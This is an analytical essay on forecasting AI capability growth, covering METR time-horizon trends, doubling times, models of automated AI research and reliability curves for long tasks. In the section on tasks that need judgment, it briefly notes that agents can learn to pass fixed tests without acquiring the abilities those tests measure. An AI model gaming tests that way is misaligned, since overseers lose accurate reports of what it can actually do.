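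Gains of this kind may be hard to repeat. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% of a company's training compute, its budget grows fiftyfold on top of any growth in the total, at modest extra cost. After that, its share can at most double, and then its budget can grow only as fast as total training compute. Some people therefore expected the old seven-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027. The earlier gains would remain even then, and two years of doubling every three and a half months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace would have.

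So far, neither Kinniment and colleagues' task horizons nor Epoch AI's index shows the slowdown. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and it rose as fast between August 2025 and June 2026 as in the eleven months before.

Judging by Kaplan's figures, better pretraining probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, so the delayed boost from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suggested would not fully explain it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, so the rise in their AECI scores from 130 to 140.5 must have come mostly from later training. But in 2026 the loss itself fell, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased November model reached 0.225.

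It is unclear how much the faster fall in loss contributed to the trend break. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capabilities. A forecaster who had foreseen this fall would have overestimated the resulting gain in capabilities.

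Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several other possible one-off causes for the jump at Mythos. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and may have caught up. It may also have enlarged its training run by an unusual amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. An increase like that brings future progress forward, and the company can't repeat it every few months.

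If the seven-month pace returned at the end of 2026, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working month in early 2028 instead of mid-2027, and a working year in early 2030 instead of late 2028.

### The AI Futures Model

In the models that predict a speed-up, AI systems are an input to research. The most detailed of these is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to replace the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

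Like Whitfill and colleagues' model, it starts with effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. It uses METR's trend to convert effective compute into a coding horizon. The user then chooses the horizon at which an AI becomes an *Automated Coder*, able to replace a company's whole coding staff. Before that point, AI does part of the coding, so researchers run experiments sooner. Algorithms then improve faster, which makes effective compute rise faster, and AI takes over more of the coding. The model also lets growth in chips and hiring slow down, which counteracts some of this acceleration.

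In this model, research consists of coding and *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Once coding is automated, additional coding helps less and less because the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run. Better taste still helps because it yields more progress from each experiment. The model's third stage begins when AI also matches the best human researchers in research taste.

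Whether progress then accelerates without more chips depends on m, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If m is greater than β, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. This happened in 38% of simulations with the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, thought most likely.

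Lifland's settings gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed a weaker boost from AI before that point. METR's findings at Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggest that this correction went too far, and the group has since shortened its forecasts.

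Much of the output depends on how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets, as with *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, and nobody can measure this well. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this setting can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa wrote that note to see whether the main conclusion would survive without the horizon. His model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it consists of two equations:

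dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln H))

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which f is one half, and v sets how quickly f rises from there. σ is the same logistic function as in METR's horizon formula.

The feedback comes from the term L / (1 − f). Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks quickly enough never to delay the work, so humans can spend all their time on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. At 90% it gets ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. More labor raises S, which raises f, which frees up more labor.

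| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labor's share of research input, α/(α + ζ) | 12% to 35% |
| How fast ideas get harder to find, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
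| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa drew values from these ranges and ran the model many times. The median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032. In most runs, research output grew 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

Kwa deliberately made several assumptions conservative. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, AI cannot compensate for a task it can't do by doing more of the others, and horizons do not grow superexponentially. The feedback also affects the date less than it might seem, because it mainly makes up for slower growth in hiring and chips after 2029. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about a two-million-fold rise in effective compute. In January 2026 effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (5 times 2.6), and at that constant rate automation would reach 99% in autumn 2031.

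The date depends most on β and the speed of automation. Setting β at 0.9 gives 2034, and Kwa found that only slow automation combined with a high β puts the date after 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim to base on a model he built in about 15 hours from educated guesses. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

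### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

These models need to match the pace of improvement in METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is about twice the earlier pace. Cotra inferred from that figure how much AI must be helping each researcher.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Capabilities depend on the product of the two, and compute growth has not sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress, doubling the total requires them to supply five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times their usual contribution. Cotra puts the required speed-up in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the acceleration are uncertain.

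In the second step she separates labor from experimental compute, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of labor, so making that progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Her estimate for several months into the faster progress is roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

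Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many people, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring.

The first two steps depend on numbers that other forecasters set differently. The table repeats both steps for METR's central estimate and for the 1.3-fold and threefold rates that would not have surprised METR. The whole table assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of normal progress. The 35% column uses the top of Kwa's range for labor's share of research input, and the 67% column uses an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

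| Overall pace | Labor's share 35% | Labor's share 50% | Labor's share 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.9-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2 times | 14-fold | 6.3-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 3 times | 53-fold | 16-fold | 7.9-fold |

At the low end of Kwa's range, where labor counts for only 12%, doubling the pace would take about 2,000 times the labor. Nobody thinks AI provides that much, so either labor counts for more than 12% or AI is not the main cause of the speed-up.

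Cotra's tenfold uplift is also hard to fit into Kwa's model, where it corresponds to 90% automation. At the middle of his ranges, effective compute must grow more than 2,000-fold to go from 37.5% to 90% automation. That would take about a year and a half even at twice the pace of January 2026, but only nine months had passed by October. AI may be taking over research tasks faster than Kwa expected, or the real uplift may be well below tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

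If the uplift is real, it may grow, because better models further speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation requires each improvement in the models to add enough labor to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labor, a single tenfold increase in labor would eventually only about double the horizon, and labor would have to keep multiplying to keep the growth rate up.

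### Whether compute will hold research back

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published six days after Cotra's post, separates two conclusions that people were drawing from the same assessment. Davidson finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A forecast for the end of 2028 depends mostly on the first conclusion.

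For the second, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He raised his estimate of the first stage a lot, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have brought a large gain in labor. He raised his estimate of the third a little, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than he had expected.

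Chips could become the limit in the second stage. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled through extra labor, without faster growth in compute. Davidson says this rules out the strict view of some economists that extra labor achieves almost nothing unless compute keeps up. Limits could still begin to matter later, which he had always found more plausible.

A standard formula from economics shows how both can be true. Let research effort be

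(½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labor and E is experimental compute, both relative to today's level. The more negative ρ is, the less one can stand in for the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the square-root rule in Cotra's derivation. The table keeps E fixed and increases only labor.

| ρ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Upper limit |
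|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cotra's rule) | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 13 | about 100 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Algorithms at Anthropic seem to be improving two to three times as fast as before. If AI labor is the cause, that rules out the last row. The other three rows are compatible with this faster progress but lead to very different futures. The AI Futures Model's median setting of −0.15 leaves plenty of room for acceleration. At −0.5, most of the possible speed-up would already have happened.

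Chips could also matter because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of six at about 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17. Extrapolating the trend gives a factor of about 91 at the scale where researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would lose access to gains of this kind.

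Small-scale tests do find slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of each year's public methods and public text from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9-fold a year, compared with the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues found using much larger models. The difference may come partly from scale and partly from reinforcement learning and companies' private methods, which these tests left out.

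Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect exists but expects it to be small. He argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that training runs grow little in that time, so their figures should include little of the benefit of scale. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to the optimistic side.

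Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. A doubling time of four months would then shrink to six to eight weeks.

### How often the trend has broken

A forecaster who trusts none of these models can still check how often the pace has changed before. Epoch AI dates the clearest break on its own index to April 2024, when growth sped up by 90%. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A 40% increase in growth shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months.

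In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The break is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of METR's tasks. Estimates of its date and size differ, which shows that a break is hard to place even two years afterward.

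METR's record covers a little under eight years, from GPT-2 in early 2019 to November 2026. If it contains one break, and breaks are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one more before the end of 2028 is about 23%. Counting Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 as a second break raises that to about 41%. One or two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a recent break might not yet be visible in the data.

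Both of those breaks were accelerations, so the record can't be used to estimate how often slowdowns occur. The chance of a slowdown has to be estimated from inputs such as compute, and OpenAI's compute growth is projected to slow around 2028, within the forecast period.

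## Whether long software tasks show advanced planning

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast horizons would grow through 2028 would have to choose the task length and success rate that would indicate an advanced-planning system. The forecaster would also have to judge whether METR's software tasks require much planning at all.

### The case for one month

METR's original paper set its threshold at one month of working time, or 167 hours, for two reasons. One is AI researcher Richard Ngo's proposal to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a time limit. As METR restates it, a "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people who get a month of working hours to do the same task. Ngo argued that such a system would beat people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. These all require long plans that change along the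 way, so a one-month AGI would very probably be an advanced-planning system.

A one-month horizon on METR's scale is much easier to reach than Ngo's one-month AGI. Ngo's definition covers most kinds of mental work and requires the AI to do better than most experts. METR's tasks are nearly all software and research, and an agent has to reach the pass mark only half the time. METR acknowledges that it is forecasting a one-month software horizon, not a one-month AGI. It still expects an AI with that horizon to be fairly capable in general, because AI performance in different areas has risen together. Ngo's argument therefore supports METR's threshold only while that correlation lasts.

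METR's other reason is that new employees need about a month to learn a job before they contribute much. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a company's code, history and priorities as a new employee does, and then take on work that depends on them. The month is a rough figure because onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year, and people often become useful partway through.

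However, METR designs its tasks to need very little background knowledge. An agent could reach a 167-hour horizon by completing large, fully specified programming jobs without learning how an organization works. The onboarding argument applies to tasks that take a month because the worker has so much to learn, and METR's original suite included no such tasks.

### Shorter and longer thresholds

A task horizon shorter than a month is enough for some purposes. METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and the best models have now reached that length. But agents can greatly speed up research while people still choose the goals and check the results, so tens of hours is too low a threshold for advanced planning.

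The AI Futures Project has used much longer horizons. In 2025, Eli Lifland's central threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten working years at 80% success. In the group's newer model, users set the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and forecasters disagree widely about the right value. Moss's comparison of trend curves went as far as 125 years. The table starts from the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026.

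| Threshold (50% horizon) | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | 5.6 | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 125 working years | 12.6 | early 2031 | early 2034 |

Errors in METR's task lengths matter less than this choice. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested would shift each date by only about five months at the recent pace.

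Hardly anyone spends ten years alone on one piece of software, so a ten-year threshold makes more sense as a safety margin than as a description of a task. If real work is harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length, a system needs a benchmark horizon much longer than its projects. Under Naam's smaller ratio of benchmark to company horizons, 33, one month of company work would require a benchmark horizon of 2.8 working years. That threshold is probably too strict, since much of the ratio seems to come from different ways of counting hours.

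### The half-life model

A 50% success rate may be enough when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, because the user can try again, but it is not enough for a plan that gets only one chance. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another.

Suppose that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. If the risk of failure is the same for every hour of human working time, the agent has a *constant hazard rate*, and its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life:

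P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, 25% on a 16-hour task and 12.5% on a 24-hour task. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives:

t_p = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it (log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145). If an agent can now do eight-hour tasks half the time, its 50% horizon would have to grow 69-fold for it to do them 99% of the time. That is 6.1 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

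| Success required on one-month tasks | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month | 2.1 | mid-2027 |
| 80% | 3.1 months | 3.7 | early 2028 |
| 90% | 6.6 months | 4.8 | mid-2028 |
| 99% | 5.8 years | 8.2 | summer 2029 |

In this model, a forecaster can demand 90% reliability and still get a date before the end of 2028, but not 99%.

### Why measured reliability is lower

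In METR's 2025 paper, 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts a ratio of about three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 3.9, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes later METR results with ratios of 4.6 for OpenAI's o3 (1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes) and 5.5 for GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes). The ratio then rose to about seven for Claude Opus 4.5 and roughly ten for Opus 4.6.

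Some of that increase comes from the way METR fits its curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the ratio for Opus 4.6 fell to about four, still more than three.

A ratio above three means that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard rate implies. Researchers have since fitted a more flexible formula, the *Weibull curve*:

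P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale. The shape κ is 1 for a constant hazard rate and below 1 if the rate seems to fall during the task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the analyst Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in 2026 that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all.

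The shapes differ in how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The last column shows how often an agent would complete tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

| Shape κ | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Extra doublings for 99% | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life) | 1/3 | 1/69 | 6.1 | 0.1% |
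| 0.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/110 | 6.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 1/5 | 1/420 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 | 10.2 | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 1/21 | 1/93,000 | 16.5 | 20% |

A shape of 0.7 matches METR's fivefold gap and raises the number of doublings needed for 99% reliability from 6.1 to 8.7, which adds ten months at the recent pace. Nobody has measured success rates that high, so the 99% column is an extrapolation. METR expects horizons at very high success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along similar trends.

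The row for people suggests that 99% is the wrong standard for matching skilled humans, who don't come close to it on METR's tasks. They fail at many short tasks, sometimes because they give up. But their success rate falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. A person and an agent with the same eight-hour 50% horizon would each succeed at half of eight-hour tasks, but on 80-hour tasks the person would succeed about 20% of the time and the agent, with a shape of 0.7, about 3%. For a forecast about long plans, the rate at which success falls with length may be as informative as the 50% horizon.

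*Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns against reading too much into the curve's shape, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 32 hours on the other half. Its risk of failure per hour is constant within each task. Its average success rate is 45% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 32-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 45% at eight hours would give only 4% at 32 hours. The agent therefore appears less likely to fail the longer it works, but only because the longer tasks it completes are the ones it finds easy.

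Repeated runs of the same task can separate these explanations, but a single success rate for each task length can't. Nguyen and Fithian found an all-or-nothing pattern in METR's repeated runs, which suggests large differences between tasks.

The reason agents fail matters for planning. Agents that fail through random slips can retry or check their work more often, but retrying won't help much if some kinds of task are beyond them. A month-long project usually contains many kinds of work, and one kind that the agent can't do may stop the project.

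### What METR's tasks leave out

A long horizon is evidence of planning only if the tasks need planning. METR's original tasks required little planning compared with real projects. A program scored every result, which limited how open-ended the tasks could be and how much they relied on value judgments. Agents never had to cooperate or compete with anyone. Very few tasks penalized a single mistake, few required careful use of a limited resource, and the environment rarely changed unless the agent changed it.

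METR calls features like these *messiness*. It checked its longer tasks for 16 of them, including novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination, and gave each task one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper, which is fairly ordinary professional work, would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each extra point of messiness cut the success rate by about 8% of its predicted value. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained, so other, unmeasured features must matter too.

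Extending that line gives a rough idea of what a research paper would require. An agent with a 50% chance on a task of average messiness would have about a 27% chance at 9 points and about a 2% chance at 15. If success falls with length as it did for the invented agent with β = 0.6 at the start, returning to 50% would take 1.7 to 6.3 doublings of the time horizon, or seven months to two years at the recent pace. This calculation goes well beyond the messiest tasks METR had, and the effect of each point may not stay constant.

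METR also found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no plateau on the messier half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates for both groups rose by 40 percentage points from the beginning of 2023. However, the "messy" tasks were messy only compared with others in the suite, and METR says its experiments could detect only large differences in trend.

The comparison may also be out of date, because its models came out in 2023 and 2024, mostly before companies trained heavily with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If this training helps clean tasks more than messy ones, the two trends could have diverged since then.

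### Making a plan and carrying it out

METR also assigned one main cause to each of 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

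The largest change from GPT-4 was that o1 rarely got stuck repeating itself. This is an improvement in carrying out tasks, because an agent that notices a dead end can try something else. Poor planning caused 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks and the counts are small. These results could mean that the agents planned well enough for these tasks, or that the tasks required too little planning to expose a weakness.

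Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning. They gave language models the plan and all the necessary facts, so the models only had to carry out many simple steps without a mistake. Larger models completed many more steps before failing, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Its horizon would grow tenfold, or more than three doublings, without any improvement in its ability to plan. This could explain some of METR's trend.

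The same experiments found that models became less accurate as a run continued, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning before answering reduced it. So the risk of failure rose during these tasks, whereas the Weibull fits to METR's data suggest that it falls. Both can be true if METR's curve combines easy and hard tasks.

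Unlike the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, agents in METR's suite have to work out their own approach. On a debugging task, they have to decide what to examine first and what to do when a fix reveals another fault. But METR sets the goal and decides what counts as success. A person starting a company has to make those decisions too, and may have to wait months to learn whether they were good ones.

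### Horizons in other fields

An advanced-planning system has to act in the world, so its abilities outside software matter. METR found exponential trends in several other domains, but the horizon lengths differed widely. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent has to read the screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor visual perception. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

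A short horizon in one field doesn't always limit an agent's plans. An agent that struggles with a graphical program may be able to use the same service through code, and an agent that can't make coffee can hire someone to make it. But a plan that depends on a weak skill at every step can't be much longer than that skill allows.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for some kinds of work. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs, a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved, did not predict whether the models succeeded. If task length does not predict success, a time horizon means very little, even for software.

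### Tasks that need judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to fill some of the gaps. Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended tasks related to AI research, two of which depend heavily on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

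METR had already used a similar test on Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model in September. The five tasks in that evaluation included a collection of rated conceptual arguments and a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). The argument test relies on human ratings because the quality of an argument, unlike training speed, is not easy to measure.

Models got better at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". It isn't clear how this fits with METR finding none of the designs useful, but the bar may be lower than what METR needs to use a design in its own work.

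These results can't yet support a trend line. Faisal reports that the update has few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" also has no unit, so we can't use it to tell whether models have improved by the equivalent of one doubling or five. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

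Epoch AI tested six models on real, everyday tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects from an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its own capabilities index. A model can therefore lead an index that merges many benchmarks and still fall short on ordinary work at a research organization. This doesn't show that the models planned badly, because work can fall short of a professional standard in many ways.

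### A delay or a different ability

Messy work may lag behind clean work by a roughly fixed number of doublings. The similar trends on METR's messier and cleaner tasks support this, as do the exponential trends in other domains. Progress on evaluation design also fits, since the best models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in about a year, the time in which horizons that double every four months grow eightfold. If the lag is constant, a forecaster can add it to the threshold. Three extra doublings would move the one-month date from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

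On the other reading, judgment without quick feedback is a different ability, which the trend doesn't track. The argument for this reading is based on how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. As Newsroom America explains, companies have more trouble using it when nobody can define success clearly or when results take a long time to arrive, as when they decide what to research next. METR's suite consists mostly of work on which this training is most effective. The time horizon could therefore pass a month, or even a year, while the ability to choose a good project improved only a little.

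METR's follow-up work gives this view some support. Agents did much worse when people judged their output as a whole than when a program applied fixed tests. An agent can learn to pass tests without learning everything the tests are meant to measure, and training against more tests won't necessarily close that gap.

A middle position fits the evidence better than either reading in its strongest form. On this view, skills learned on checkable tasks carry over only partly to judgment, so the lag grows as horizons lengthen. If judgment tasks improved at half the pace of clean ones, three missing doublings would take two years instead of one. If judgment were completely separate from the trend, there would be little reason to expect evaluation design to improve in step with coding. A constant lag is also doubtful, because the best evidence for it comes from 2023 and 2024 models and from tasks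 that scored 8 or less for messiness.

### Tests that could separate them

The most direct test would repeat the same judgment tasks with each new generation of models. Judges would score AI and human work together without knowing which was which, so that their standards couldn't drift as the models improved. If judgment only lags behind the task horizon, judgment scores should rise whenever the horizon does. If the horizon doubled several times and judgment scores barely changed, that would be strong evidence against a simple lag.

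Another experiment could keep the task fixed and change only the feedback. One group of agents would see test results immediately, another after a long wait and a third not at all. The drop in success, converted into doublings of task length, would measure the effect of delayed or missing feedback. If that effect stayed the same across generations of agents, it would support adding a constant to the threshold. If it grew, the headline horizon would increasingly overstate what agents can do without quick feedback.

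Researchers could isolate planning by swapping plans between agents and human experts. An agent would attempt a long project in two separate runs, one with its own plan and one with an expert's. Experts would carry out plans written by the agent and by other experts. If an expert's plan greatly improved the agent's results, planning would be the agent's main limitation. If it made little difference, and experts did well with the agent's plans, the remaining weakness would be in execution. METR's trend is better evidence about execution than about planning.

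Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking horizons against diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark expands to longer tasks. A forecaster could also estimate each model's ability from checkable tasks alone, then use that estimate to predict the model's results on judgment tasks. If the newest models repeatedly did worse than predicted, that would be evidence of a second ability that is growing more slowly.

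All these tests are hardest to run on the plans that matter most. It can take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. At the recent pace, the horizon of the best models doubles three times in a year, so by the time the results were in, the tested agents would have about an eighth of the horizon of the newest ones.

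## Calculating a probability for a given date

A forecaster who has chosen a starting level, a doubling time, some curves and a threshold still has to combine them into a probability. The easiest way is to begin with one value for each input and then replace the values with ranges, one kind of uncertainty at a time. In the example here, the first step is to estimate when AI will reach a 50% horizon of one working month, and the second is to estimate the probability that an advanced-planning system will exist by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030.

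### A fixed trend

If each input is a single value, the crossing date is the start date plus N × d, where N is the number of doublings needed and d is the doubling time. N equals log₂(threshold / current horizon). Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. A second calculation can start from November 20, 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published the TH2 results. According to news reports, the best horizon is about a work week, or 40 hours, which leaves 2.1 doublings.

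| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days (TH2) | late March 2027 | early July 2027 |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | June 2027 | mid-August 2027 |
| 212 days (original estimate) | April 2028 | end of January 2028 |

At 131 days per doubling, the February run implies a horizon of 55 hours by November 20. The reported figure was lower, so the November run gives a date two months later than the February run. The change of task suite could easily explain a difference of that size. The November run's date is also slightly too late, because it counts from the day METR published the result instead of the model's earlier release.

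A fixed trend gives only a yes-or-no result for a given date. The task horizon passes a working month by the end of 2027 if it doubles every 110 or 131 days, but not if it doubles every 212 days.

### Ranges in place of single values

To get a probability, the forecaster gives N and d a range each and works out how often their product fits into the time available, t:

P(crossing by date) = P(N × d ≤ t)

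A computer can do this by drawing thousands of random pairs of N and d and counting the share that meets the condition.

In its 2025 paper, METR calculated the date of a one-month horizon 10,000 times, randomly varying the selection of tasks, runs and models, some analysis settings, and the noise in the human times. The central date was late 2029, and the 80% interval was about two years wide. Most of that width came from the tasks and runs. When METR used only the 2024–2025 trend, which was based on six models, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

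The doubling time mattered most in that analysis. METR started from o1's 39-minute horizon, about eight doublings short of a month, and used a doubling time of 218 days. A doubling time twice as long would delay the crossing by 4.8 years, whereas a starting horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years.

Errors in the doubling time now matter less, relative to errors in the starting level, because fewer doublings remain. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by N, the number of doublings left, so an error of 10 days per doubling moves the date by 80 days when eight doublings remain and by 20 days when two remain. An error in the starting level moves the date by the same amount however many doublings remain. METR's published 95% intervals show how much the relative importance of the two errors has changed.

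| | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model's horizon | 56 minutes (28–94) | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Doubling time | 212 days (171–249) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doublings to one working month | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Shift in date across the range of horizons | 370 days | 480 days |
| Shift in date across the range of doubling times | 580 days | 205 days |

The starting level now moves the date more than twice as far as the doubling time does. The errors that ErnestScribbler tested affect the February run similarly. Errors in the horizons move its date by about 157 days, and errors in the doubling time move it by at most 50.

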